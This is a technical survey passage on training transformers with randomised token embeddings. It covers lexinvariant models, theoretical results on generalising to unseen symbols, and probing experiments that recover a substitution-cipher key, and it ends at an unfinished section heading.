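# Randomising transformer inputs during training: what models learn from token identity and what from structure

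## What can be randomised, and what the result tells us

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in a sequence of symbols and usually predicts the next one. It can base this prediction on two kinds of evidence. The first is what it learned about particular symbols during training, for instance that "barked" often follows "dog". The second is the arrangement of the current sequence. For example, after "wug dax fep wug", "dax" is a sensible guess even if you have never seen these words before, because "dax" followed "wug" earlier. Ordinary text provides both kinds of evidence at once, so a model's success on it is little evidence of how much the model relies on each. Researchers have separated the two by making one of them random during training and measuring what the model still learns.

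### From text to numbers and back

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. "The dog saw the cat" might become 5, 212, 87, 5, 340. The numbers are arbitrary, so tokens with nearby numbers are not necessarily similar. The model therefore looks each number up in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each vocabulary item. Both occurrences of "the" get the same embedding. The embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them until they hold much of what the model has learned about each item independently of context.

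Later layers add context through attention, which compares the vector at one position with the vectors at others and takes a weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The comparison itself does not depend on the tokens' positions, so position information has to enter separately. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this happens in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by angles that grow with position. Position then affects the score for a pair of tokens only through the distance between them. Models that process text from left to right also have a causal mask, which restricts each position to itself and the positions before it. The mask alone provides some information about position, since the first token has one vector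 to average and the hundredth has a hundred.

Models with the mask and no position embeddings do learn language, but in the experiments of Gelberg and colleagues they stayed behind models with rotary embeddings throughout a run of 16 billion tokens. RoBERTa, an older model that looks in both directions at once and so has no such mask, fares far worse. It reached a perplexity of 354.0 without position embeddings and 4.3 with them, according to *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020). (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates among which a model is still choosing, so lower is better.)

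At the far end the model has to turn a vector back into a token. It keeps a second table, the unembedding matrix, with one vector u for every vocabulary item. It multiplies its final vector h with each of them and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(h · u_v) / Σ_w exp(h · u_w)

Here v is the candidate token and w runs over the whole vocabulary. Many models use a single matrix for both the input and output embeddings, which are then called tied. Tying makes small models considerably smaller. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two matrices make up about 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The Qwen3 family ties its embeddings in models of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings*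 (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 among those that do not.

A tied matrix, which serves as both the embedding and the unembedding, mostly resembles an output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B after fitting a linear map between their embedding tables. The tied vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's unembeddings and 0.525 with its embeddings, where 1 would mean the same direction. The two runs used different versions of the training data, but in a second pair of models the tied vectors were also closer to the unembeddings.

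In a tied model, which uses the same table for embeddings and unembeddings, randomising the input also randomises the output. In an untied model, the researcher can randomise the input alone, but the unembeddings still store information about each token. This includes its frequency, since the length of an unembedding vector varies with how common the token is.

### Identity, structure and relabelling

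*Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) offers a clear way to separate what a token is from how tokens are arranged. It uses a one-to-one renaming π of the vocabulary, applied to every token of a sequence. With letters as tokens, a renaming that sends a to e, b to c, i to o, g to p and n to k, and leaves the space unchanged, turns "a big banana" into "e cop cekeke". The two strings differ in token identity because every letter has changed, but they have the same structure. If we number the letters in order of first appearance, both strings become 1 234 215151. Structure here means whatever stays the same under every such renaming, including repetition, order and co-occurrence within the sequence.

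A model that makes no use of identity at all must treat a sequence and its relabellings alike:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every π

Huang and colleagues build what they call a lexinvariant model by giving every token a new random vector in each training sequence and using the same vectors to read out the model's prediction.

Most practical problems don't require relabelling every token. In the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, λx.x+1 and λy.y+1 are the same function, but swapping the plus sign with the λ would produce nonsense. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) therefore split the vocabulary into tokens with a fixed meaning and interchangeable tokens, and permute only the interchangeable ones. They also point out that the usual fixed embedding table has no row for a symbol added to the vocabulary after training.

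### The channels, and how often to redraw

Researchers can randomise more than token identity. The table shows the main options applied to the sentence "the dog saw the cat", with words as tokens. The last three rows use renaming to illustrate the resampling interval, which is how often the researcher redraws the random choice.

| What the researcher changes | The sentence becomes | What the model can still use |
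|---|---|---|
| Identity: rename every token consistently | sky red tin sky owl | Repetition, order, co-occurrence |
| Position labels: draw increasing numbers in place of 1 to 5 | the (3) dog (8) saw (11) the (20) cat (42) | Identity and order, without exact distances |
| Order: shuffle the tokens | saw the cat dog the | Which tokens occur, and how often |
| Segmentation: cut the same text at other points | the / d / og / sa / w / the / cat | The characters and their order |
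| Content, by masking: blank out some tokens | the ___ saw the cat | The context around the gap |
| Content, by noise: add a small random vector to each embedding | the dog saw the cat, with every vector slightly off | Order, and a blurred identity |
| Interval: rename once for the whole run | sky red tin sky owl, in every sequence | Everything, since the new names are as stable as the old |
| Interval: rename every k training steps | sky red tin sky owl for k steps, then hat ice pen hat jug | Structure, and identities learned since the last draw |
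| Interval: rename for every sequence | sky red tin sky owl in one sequence, hat ice pen hat jug in the next | Structure alone |

Two rows can look alike but remove different information. Masking hides a token's identity and leaves its context, which is why *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses it. But masking also hides repetition. If both copies of "sky" are masked in "sky red tin sky owl", a reader can no longer tell that the first and fourth words are the same.

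How often the randomisation is repeated can matter more than which channel is randomised. Renaming the tokens once at the start of training doesn't affect a standard model, because its embeddings begin as random vectors and it learns the new names as readily as the old ones. Freezing randomly drawn embeddings is stricter. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) freezes position embeddings in this way, but the layers above can still learn what each frozen vector stands for. Active forgetting re-initialises the embedding matrix every fixed number of steps, which lets associations form and then erases them. Only a new draw for every sequence prevents associations from forming at all. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) does this with small transformers that solve arithmetic problems in which each token stands for a different element from one sequence to the next.

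### In-weights, in-context and structural in-context learning

The terms for what a model has learned follow the same division. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the parameters, including the embeddings. In-context learning means answering from information in the current input, without changing the weights. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with the word "green". A model has probably stored the word as an adjective, but can still work out from the surrounding words that it is a noun in "The child sat on the main green".

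Most tests of in-context learning leave the trained embeddings in place, so stored knowledge about the words can help. Anand and colleagues call success in such tests conditional in-context learning. They test for a more demanding ability, structural in-context learning, by replacing the embeddings of one or more relevant tokens with random vectors and checking whether the model can still do the task. In one version, the sentences have the form "The [noun] is [adjective]" with random vectors in both slots, like "the gluck is wug" to an English speaker. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, then identifies which slot holds the noun. A random vector has no part of speech, so a reliably right answer must come from the sentence. A companion test puts the two strategies in conflict with sentences such as "The happy is dog", where a word the model has learned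 as an adjective appears in the noun's position.

Structural in-context learning is a weaker property than lexinvariance, because the model may depend on what it has learned about "the" and "is" as long as it does not depend on having learned the words in the slots.

A pass on the random-embedding test is easier to interpret than a failure. A model may fail because it depends on the stored content of the embedding, or because its layers have never processed a vector like this one, even though the rest of the sentence contained all the information they needed. The same ambiguity affects every experiment that alters a model's input after training.

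### Training-time and test-time evidence

Randomising a channel throughout training, and testing under the same conditions, shows what a model can learn without that channel. The result is a lower bound, since a larger model or a longer run might learn more. Perturbing a trained model instead shows what that particular model relies on.

Damaging a model's inputs only at test time can give a very different result from damaging them during training as well. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. An image classifier trained on intact photographs scored 76.68% on intact photographs but 0.5% on damaged ones. The same architecture, trained from scratch on damaged photographs, reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the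 information the classifier needed, and the first classifier failed largely because they were unlike anything in its training.

Retraining also has a limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because it produces a different network. If two features carry the same information, the retrained network will use whichever is left. A good score after retraining therefore does not show that the original network did not use the missing feature. The original network may have relied on it heavily because it was the easier of the two to learn.

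For text, O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, ran the same alterations both ways. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia articles, altered a stretch of 512 earlier tokens and left the more recent ones intact. For each alteration they trained a separate model and computed the share of the context's usefulness that had gone:

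share lost = (loss with altered context − loss with full context) / (loss with no extra context − loss with full context)

A score of zero means that the alteration removed nothing the model could use, and one means that the altered context helped no more than having no extra context. Over the first 256 tokens after the altered stretch, shuffling words within groups of three removed 14% of the usable information, and deleting every word except nouns removed 20%. A second experiment applied the alterations to a finished model that had never trained on them. The local shuffles were still among the least harmful, but the deletions now did serious damage. A model trained without the verbs, adjectives and function words in distant context predicts almost as well as one trained with them, but the second experiment alone would have led us to conclude that these words carry a great deal of information.

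O'Connor and Andreas found that, further from the altered stretch, models that saw only content words predicted slightly better than models with the full text. Deleting words cannot add information, so the training-time figure should not be taken as a pure measure of information. They suspect that the reduced context left fewer accidental patterns in the training articles to memorise, so the models overfit less.

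How much a trained model relies on a cue depends on how useful that cue was in training. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained small GPT-2 models on altered English and tested them on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, with the test sentences altered to match. Guessing would give 50%. Models trained on normal text scored 72.7%, those trained with function words ("the", "of", "is") in their usual places but with shuffled identities scored 67.0%, and those trained without function words scored 60.7%. The researchers then deleted the function words from the test sentences. Scores fell most for the model trained on normal English and least for the models in whose training text function words were never a dependable guide to phrase structure. Blocking attention to the function words while keeping their places in the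 sentence did less harm than deleting them, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the value of position. Part of the difference may again be due to unfamiliarity, since deletion also brings together words that were seldom adjacent in training.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that setting a feature to zero or to its average, replacing it with a random value, and adding noise can all create inputs that never occurred in training. One way to reduce this problem is to draw the replacement from values that are plausible given everything else. In the sample sentence, "dog" could be replaced with "boy", but not with "of". In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that when inputs are unfamiliar, the measured importance of a word depends partly on accidents such as the random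 weights from which training began. They propose changing the training process to address this.

A middle course is to retrain the model briefly after the change. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with rotary position embeddings for 14 billion tokens, then removed the embeddings and trained it for another 2 billion. It performed as well as a model that had kept them for all 16 billion tokens, and better than one that had never had them. The embeddings had helped the model to learn but were no longer needed afterwards, which neither type of experiment would have shown alone. At a much larger scale, *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that removing the main position encoding from a model of 120 billion parameters raised the loss by about 0.12 nats, equivalent to a perplexity about 13% higher, and that the model soon recovered. The quick recovery suggests that most of the initial damage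 occurred because the model was not used to working without the encoding. It does not prove this, because the extra training may also have taught the model to get position from another source, perhaps the causal mask.

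## What has been proved about learning without fixed symbol meanings

Because a lexinvariant model treats a text and its relabellings alike, it starts every text with no information about what any symbol stands for. It must infer this from the text itself, as in solving a substitution cipher. Huang and colleagues prove that, on a long enough text, an ideal lexinvariant model predicts almost as well as an ideal model with fixed symbol meanings. Other researchers have studied what transformers learn by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

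### Working out the renaming from the text

Let p be the true probability distribution of a language with d tokens. Huang and colleagues define a lexinvariant counterpart, p′, by averaging over all renamings:

p′(x₁, …, xₙ) = E_π[p(π⁻¹(x₁), …, π⁻¹(xₙ))]

Here π is a random choice among the d! possible renamings, π⁻¹ undoes it, and E_π is the average over π. To compute p′ for a text, we undo every possible renaming, take the probability of each result in the real language, and average these probabilities. Renaming the text first only changes the order of the probabilities, so their average stays the same and p′ is lexinvariant.

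Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a language with two letters and two equally likely texts, babbbb and ababab. The two possible renamings leave the letters unchanged or swap them. Swapping turns the texts into abaaaa and bababa, so p′ gives each of the four strings a probability of 1/4. The table goes through ababab letter by letter.

| Text so far | Next letter in the true language | Next letter under p′ |
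|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | a or b, even odds | a or b, even odds |
| a | b | b |
| ab | a | a |
| aba | b | a or b, even odds |
| abab | a | a |
| ababa | b | b |

After "aba", p′ cannot distinguish ababab from a renamed babbbb, which would continue with an a. The fourth letter shows which string it is, and after that p′ predicts as well as the true distribution. We can measure the error at each step by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. It is 1 after "aba" and 0 at the other five steps, so it averages 1/6.

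The general result holds because the only step with an error is also the step that reveals the renaming. If the renamings that are still plausible disagree about the next token, seeing that token will help to rule some of them out. If they agree, the prediction is the same whichever one is correct. A language may have two symbols with identical roles, which no amount of text could tell apart, but this would not add to p′'s error.

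The theorem covers any language with d tokens. For an allowed error ε and an allowed failure probability δ, both between 0 and 1/2, it guarantees that

(1/T) · Σₜ ‖p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − p′(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)‖₁ ≤ ε

with probability greater than 1 − δ, once the length of the text satisfies T ≥ (d/ε⁴) · polylog(d, 1/ε, 1/δ). The polylog factor is made up of powers of logarithms. Apart from that factor, halving the error takes sixteen times as much text.

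The proof uses Hedge, a method by Freund and Schapire for combining the forecasts of many experts. Each of the d! renamings has one expert, which predicts the next token as if its renaming were correct. All experts start with equal weight. After each token, Hedge multiplies each expert's weight by the probability it gave that token, so experts with a wrong renaming lose influence. This update is the same as Bayes' rule, and the weighted average of the forecasts is exactly p′. Standard results on Hedge limit how much worse the combined forecast can be than that of any single expert, including the one with the correct renaming. The limit depends on log(d!), which is roughly d log d, so the required length of text grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. The remaining steps convert this gap in log-probability into an L1 distance.

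The guarantee requires very long texts. For a vocabulary of d = 128 characters and an error of ε = 0.1, d/ε⁴ is about 1.3 million tokens before the logarithmic factors. With the constants from the proof and a failure probability of 10%, the requirement rises to roughly 13 trillion tokens. The models in Huang and colleagues' experiments had a context of only 512 tokens.

A more direct calculation gives a smaller number. The correct renaming is one of the d! terms in the average, so p′ gives every text at least 1/d! of its true probability. Its total loss in log-probability is therefore at most log₂(d!) bits, however long the text is. For 128 characters this is about 716 bits, the information needed to write down the whole key. Pinsker's inequality, which relates such losses to L1 distance, then bounds the expected average error by √(2 ln(d!)/T). This bound falls to 0.1 at about 99,000 characters,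 still nearly 200 times the context in the experiments.

Trained lexinvariant models nevertheless come close to standard ones within 512 characters of ordinary text. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which has to cover every possible language, including those where a model can work out the renaming only very slowly. A model can work it out much faster from English spelling or computer code. The theorem also limits only the average error over the whole text, so the first predictions may be poor.

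### Templates and unseen symbols

The convergence theorem shows that the arrangement of the tokens contains enough information, but not whether a network can learn to use it. Nobody could compute p′ directly, because 128! has 216 digits.

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) study the learning process itself. Symbols keep their names throughout training, and the test strings have the same structure but use symbols that never occurred in training. They define "the same structure" using templates, which are strings made of fixed tokens and wildcards, written as Greek letters. A substitution map replaces each wildcard with a distinct token that does not already appear in the template. The template ααβST therefore matches QQRST, but not QQQST, where α and β have become the same token, or QQSST, where β has become S.

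The network has to predict each template's label from the string. In the simplest task, αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1, so the network must decide whether two symbols are the same or different. The training data might be AA and BB with +1, and AB and BA with −1. A network could memorise these four strings, but to label CC and CD correctly it has to use the relation between the two symbols. The same framework covers small programs, such as "α=1; β=-1; print(α)", and word problems, such as "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?"

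Success depends on how varied the training symbols are, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues measure by a quantity ρ:

ρ = min over templates z and tokens t of 1 / P(t replaces a wildcard in z)

The most frequently used symbol in any template determines ρ. If the same/different task draws its symbols evenly from an alphabet of 100, a given symbol appears in 1 in 100 strings of the form αα and 2 in 100 of the form αβ, so ρ is 50.

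For a simplified transformer, they prove that the error on any string x that matches a template z, with familiar or unseen symbols, satisfies

|predicted label − correct label| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). Here n is the number of training strings, and c and C are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings but not on n or ρ. The term with n reflects noise in the training labels and shrinks as the number of examples grows. The term with ρ shrinks only if the training data use more symbols. With an alphabet of 100, a million extra examples would leave it unchanged, and halving it would take an alphabet of 400. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable C exists, so it cannot tell us how many symbols a particular task needs.

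### Why fully connected networks fail

The result does not extend to fully connected networks, which have no attention. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that these networks fail on unseen symbols when all the templates consist of wildcards. Such a network has separate input weights for each symbol in each position. If C and D never occur in training, their weights carry no information from the data, and nothing connects C's weights in the first position to its weights in the second. The trained network's output, averaged over the random starting weights, is therefore the same for CC as for CD. The correct labels are +1 and −1, so the expected squared error is at least 1 for one of the two strings, which is no better than always answering 0.

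This failure occurs with any number of training examples, and with both plain gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant. Large fully connected networks can approximate practically any function, so weights that solve the task exist, but training does not find them.

In a transformer, C has the same embedding in both places, so attention can compare them. If X is a matrix with one row for each position and a single 1 in each row to mark the token there, the product XXᵀ records which positions hold the same token:

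- for CC, XXᵀ = [1 1; 1 1]
- for CD, XXᵀ = [1 0; 0 1]

Renaming the symbols leaves XXᵀ unchanged.

The positive proof relies on this difference. In the simplified transformer, training reduces to a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new string from its similarity to each training string. The similarity function K does not change if we rename the tokens of both strings in the same way. If two strings share no symbols, their similarity therefore depends only on their templates. For the same/different task, this leaves a table of four numbers:

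N = [K(AA, BB)  K(AA, BC); K(BC, AA)  K(AB, CD)]

If N is invertible, the two templates have distinguishable patterns of similarity to the training data. An unseen string such as EE then has almost the same pattern as the training strings of the form αα, so it gets their label. For a fully connected network, similarity depends only on how many places hold the same token in both strings. Strings that share no tokens have no such places, so all four numbers in N are equal and the two templates' patterns are identical. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that N is invertible for the transformer with almost any choice of its settings.

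### What the kernel limit leaves out

The proof considerably simplifies both the transformer and its training. The model has one attention layer and one fully connected layer, and its width, embedding dimension and attention-head dimension all go to infinity. Only the final layer of weights is trained, in infinitely small steps with a squared-error loss, while all earlier weights keep their random starting values. The activation function is a cosine, chosen for technical convenience, though Boix-Adserà and colleagues conjecture that most other functions would work.

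Freezing the embeddings matters most for the question of token identity, because an unseen symbol then has the same kind of random vector as a familiar one. Ordinary training changes the embeddings of symbols in the data differently from those of unseen symbols. The theorem therefore leaves out one of the main ways a transformer can come to depend on familiar symbols.

Experiments on two-layer transformers with all weights trained suggest that the conclusion holds beyond the theorem's assumptions. Performance on unseen symbols improved as the training set grew. Networks with only the final layer trained could also generalise, as the theory predicts, but they needed more examples and more passes through the data. Boix-Adserà and colleagues have not settled why. The theorem therefore does not reliably indicate how much data a real network needs, even where it correctly predicts that the network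 will eventually succeed.

The experiments do not separate the two terms of the bound, because each run with n training strings also used an alphabet of n symbols, so the number of examples and the variety of symbols grew together. They do show that a learning rate that is too high or too low can hurt performance on unseen symbols even when the loss on the training strings is close to zero.

The proof also suggested a way to make transformers learn such tasks from less data. An attention head computes

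softmax(X W_K W_Qᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V W_Oᵀ

where the rows of X are now the embeddings. The product W_K W_Qᵀ determines which positions attend to which, and W_V W_Oᵀ determines what information they pass on. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replace W_K W_Qᵀ with W_K W_Qᵀ + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a single number that the head learns. This adds aXXᵀ to the attention scores, so a head can attend to matching symbols by increasing a, without first having to learn a whole matrix that does the same. On several template tasks, the change reduced the amount of training data needed by about a factor of ten.

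### Copying a symbol that never occurred in training

In the tasks so far, the label was a number, but a language model has to output a token. After `print("dog")`, for example, it should output "dog" even if that token never appeared in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues simplify this to a copying task in which the template and the label are both α, where α stands for any token. The network trains on A → A, B → B and C → C, and is then tested on D → D.

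They prove that, for a transformer that has only attention and ties its embeddings to its unembeddings, the initial rate at which training lowers the loss on D goes to zero as the embedding dimension grows, even while the loss on the training symbols falls at a steady rate. The early updates strengthen the connection from A's vector to itself, and likewise for B and C. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other, so these updates have almost no effect on D. In the experiments, copying also got worse as the embeddings got larger.

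The remedy is to replace W_V W_Oᵀ with W_V W_Oᵀ + bI, where b is again a single learned number for each head. The head then passes on a copy of whatever it attends to, scaled by b. Training on A, B and C increases b, which also strengthens the copying of D. With this change and suitable learning rates, the loss on the unseen symbol falls from the start, at a rate that does not vanish in large networks.

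Both copying theorems describe only the beginning of training. They do not rule out that an unmodified transformer learns to copy later, or that the modified one runs into other problems. *To See the Unseen* (2026) argues that models generalise poorly to unseen tokens because the embeddings and unembeddings of those tokens collapse, and reports that the modifications work less well when a problem contains several unseen variables.

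Boix-Adserà and colleagues also tried both modifications on ordinary text, training GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, from scratch on two collections of Wikipedia articles. Adding a and b to every head took 288 extra parameters. Perplexity fell by about 5.5% on the smaller collection, Wikitext-2 (from 64.00 to 60.46), and by about 2.6% on the larger one, Wikitext-103 (from 16.83 to 16.40). The researchers made both changes at once, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

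Large-scale training may produce something similar without any modification. A pretrained GPT-2 learned to tell αβα from αββ better than a randomly initialised one. Some of the pretrained model's attention heads had unusually large values along the diagonal of their weight matrices, the pattern that aI and bI add. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that these diagonals may explain the advantage, but they did not test this by removing them.

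### How relabelling constrains the gradient

The kernel theorem assumes frozen attention weights, and the copying theorems cover only the very start of training. To follow attention weights through a whole training run, researchers have used the model's symmetry under relabelling. They start from a lemma in *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), which shows that the model's probabilities stay the same if we rename the vocabulary, reorder the rows of the embedding and output matrices to match, and leave every other weight unchanged.

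If every renamed version of a training sequence is as likely as the original, the gradient averaged over all the data has no bias towards any token name. For example, a matrix with a score for every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 128 contains 16,384 numbers. If they all start at zero, every token's score with itself must receive the same update, and so must every score between two different tokens. Two numbers are therefore enough to describe the matrix throughout training. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a simplified transformer, where starting the attention and output weights at zero is sufficient.

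*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to data that mix structure with fixed associations. Each sequence is a list of short blocks of tokens, and the model has to predict how the last block continues. For instance, after "ab, gh, a", the answer is "b". Common tokens also form fixed pairs, just as "Turing" often follows "Alan". Rare tokens have no fixed partner and get new random embeddings for every sequence, as in a lexinvariant model.

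These data have two symmetries. Renaming the common tokens leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged, provided the pairs stay together. Each block has a random positional offset, as though an unknown number of irrelevant words stood between blocks, and shifting these offsets also leaves the distribution unchanged. The average gradient must respect both symmetries, so an attention head has only a few possible operations. It can match a token with itself or its partner, and a position with itself or one a few places earlier in the block.

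Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights combine only such operations at some point in training, they will do so for the rest of training. In that case, 28 numbers describe all the learned attention and output weights of a transformer with two layers and one head in each. Four come from the first layer and 16 from the second, which can apply the same four operations to original tokens or to information that the first head has moved. The other eight come from the output layer.

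In Musat and colleagues' experiments, learning concentrated on four of the 28 numbers. Three of these form an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. One makes the first layer attend to the previous token, another makes the second layer look for a match, and the third turns the retrieved token into the prediction. The fourth number, which controls in-weights learning, measures how strongly the model predicts a token's usual partner regardless of context. When the researchers restricted training to these four numbers, learning followed much the same course as in the unrestricted network.

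The memorised pairs came first and slowed down the induction head. Let f_r be the proportion of rare tokens and f_v the proportion of cases in which a common token's continuation is not its usual partner. Once the model has memorised the pairs, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to approximately this fraction of its former size:

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

With 10% rare tokens and 20% exceptions, the fraction is 0.28. If there are no rare tokens and no exceptions, it is zero, because memorisation is enough to answer every question. If all tokens are rare, it is one. The formula explains why resampling identity for every sequence favours in-context learning. Memorised associations can no longer reduce the loss, so they no longer reduce the induction head's gradient. Repeating the relevant block b times within a sequence also makes this gradient about b times as large when most blocks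 are irrelevant to the answer.

A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction head from any two of its layers, and symmetry does not determine which two it uses. Musat and colleagues found that the initial weights determined this, sometimes with sharp boundaries between the outcomes.

Their theorem applies only to weights that already have the symmetric form, which ordinary random weights do not. In the experiments, weights move towards that form during training, but Musat and colleagues do not prove that this must happen. The theorem also concerns the gradient averaged over all possible data, whereas real training uses small random batches, which satisfy the symmetry only approximately.

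Unlike the kernel analysis, the analysis by Musat and colleagues allows several layers of attention to learn together, does not require infinite width, and uses the cross-entropy loss of real language models. However, it does not bound the final error or estimate how much data the model needs. In the kernel analysis, unfamiliar symbols appear only in the test, so the proof has to show that the model can handle them. Musat and colleagues include them in training by resampling the embeddings of rare tokens.

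Neither approach trains the embeddings. Musat and colleagues fix them at right angles to each other and also fix the matrices that carry information out of each attention head. They sketch an extension that trains those matrices, but without a complete proof. Neither set of guarantees therefore covers transformers that train their own embeddings, as nearly all language models do.

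## Language models trained on text whose symbols are renamed in every sequence

Because a lexinvariant model gets new random vectors for every sequence, what it learns about a particular vector is useless in the next sequence. Huang and colleagues' models, trained on real text, still learned to predict English and computer code, though less well than ordinary models, by a margin that depends strongly on vocabulary size.

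### A new set of vectors for every sequence

Before each training sequence, the program draws a new vector for every item in the vocabulary. Each coordinate comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If the tokens are characters, the four a's in "a big banana" share one vector and the two b's share another, so the transformer can detect which positions match. The embedding layer learns only a scale and a shift for the vectors.

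The same random vectors serve as unembeddings. To predict an n, the network must output a vector close to n's vector in this sequence, which it can do by copying information from an earlier n. It cannot do this for a letter that has not yet occurred, because that letter's vector has not entered the network. Averaged over the random draws, the network therefore assigns the same probability to every letter that has not yet occurred. With a trained unembedding matrix, these probabilities would differ, because the matrix stores how common each letter is.

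Let E be one draw of the vectors, and let T be the probability that the transformer gives to a text with those vectors. The model's probability is the average over all draws:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = average over E of T(E(x₁), …, E(xₙ))

Relabelling a text does not change this average, just as it did not change p′, but it can change the probability computed from a single draw. With one draw, "A big banana" and "e cop cekeke" enter the network as different vectors and may get slightly different probabilities.

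Training uses one draw per sequence and the ordinary next-token loss. This amounts to averaging the loss over draws, which is not quite the same as computing the loss of the averaged probability:

−log(average of T) ≤ average of (−log T)

Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the truly invariant model. The bound is close to that loss if the network's predictions hardly vary from one random renaming to the next.

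Huang and colleagues trained models with 150 million parameters and 12 layers on sequences of 512 tokens. Each run took 250,000 steps of 64 sequences, or about 8.2 billion tokens. They used three collections: the Pile, which combines text from 22 sources; Wiki-40B, which contains Wikipedia articles in more than 40 languages; and code from GitHub. For each collection, they trained lexinvariant and standard models with a vocabulary of either 128 characters or about 32,000 word pieces.

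### How close the predictions come

With the character vocabulary on the Pile, the lexinvariant model reached a perplexity of 3.38 after 511 characters, against 2.00 for the standard model. Over those characters, the gap fell from nine times the standard model's average perplexity to about 0.7 times. The final difference is still considerable, at about 1.76 bits per character against 1, although Huang and colleagues call the final figures almost comparable. The perplexity curves come from only 100 sequences and are smoothed over windows of 100 characters.

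Some of this gap may remain because 511 characters are too few to identify every symbol. An ideal lexinvariant model would lose at most 716 bits in total from not knowing the renaming of an alphabet of 128 characters, so a gap of 0.76 bits per character could last for only about 950 characters. The rest of the gap may come from the network itself, which has to learn to decipher as well as to predict with the same number of parameters. Longer contexts and larger models would help to separate these explanations, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment at a larger scale.

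With 32,000 word pieces, the lexinvariant model's perplexity started in the thousands and approached the standard model's much more slowly. Specifying a renaming of 32,000 items takes about 430,000 bits, compared with 716 for the characters. A sequence of 512 tokens contains only a small part of this vocabulary, and many of its tokens occur only once. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model still improves because spaces, punctuation and articles recur often enough to reveal some grammar.

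The gap closed faster on GitHub code than on Wikipedia text. The researchers attribute this to code's stricter structure, which makes the roles of its symbols easier to work out.

### Reading the cipher key out of the model

A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another symbol throughout a text. A lexinvariant model continues the ciphertext just as it would the original, except that it uses the cipher's symbols. We therefore cannot tell directly from its predictions whether it has identified "%" as l.

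Huang and colleagues looked for this information with a probe. They froze the trained model, gave it text with random vectors as before, and passed its final-layer vector at each position to a small two-layer network that had to identify the actual character there. Unlike the language model, this network had an output table that stayed the same for all sequences, so it could learn the real letter names. They trained the probe for 10,000 steps on the same text as the language model.

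For the test, they enciphered the lowercase letters and collected the probe's predictions over windows of 100 characters. They then assigned each cipher symbol the letter that the probe had predicted most often for it. In the last window of each text, an average of 99.6% of these assignments were correct across 1,000 texts. Accuracy was much lower near the beginning and rose as the model processed more text.

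The probe's probabilities also narrowed as the context ruled out other letters. In a short story about a man called Joe, the researchers replaced every b with z, so that he carried a "zat". At first the probe gave most of its probability to b, h, c and m, which would make the word bat, hat, cat or mat. It settled on b near the end, after phrases such as "flew zackward".

A trained probe can do part of the computation itself, so its accuracy may overstate what the model has computed. The design limits this problem because the random vector for "%" has no connection with l and the probe works on one position at a time. Any evidence that "%" means l must therefore come from information the frozen model extracted from the surrounding text. But the probe supplies the letter names. The model may represent only that a symbol plays a certain role in common words, while the probe has learned from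 labelled examples that this role belongs to l.

The probe's accuracy also does not prove that the language model uses this information to make its predictions. A stronger test would change a symbol's representation from l to, say, r and check whether the next predictions change to match. Huang and colleagues interpret their results as approximate Bayesian inference about the cipher key, as in the theoretical model. The narrowing probabilities fit this interpretation, but the researchers did not compare them with exact Bayesian probabilities.

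Another example uses the vocabulary of word pieces. The model was given a story set in a café and had to pick which of four words, "restaurants", "music", "coffee" or "father", was a drink. It picked "coffee", although the word had occurred only once in the story. Since a random choice would be right a quarter of the time, this one example is weak evidence that the model can infer the meanings of rare words.

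### How many different renamings are needed

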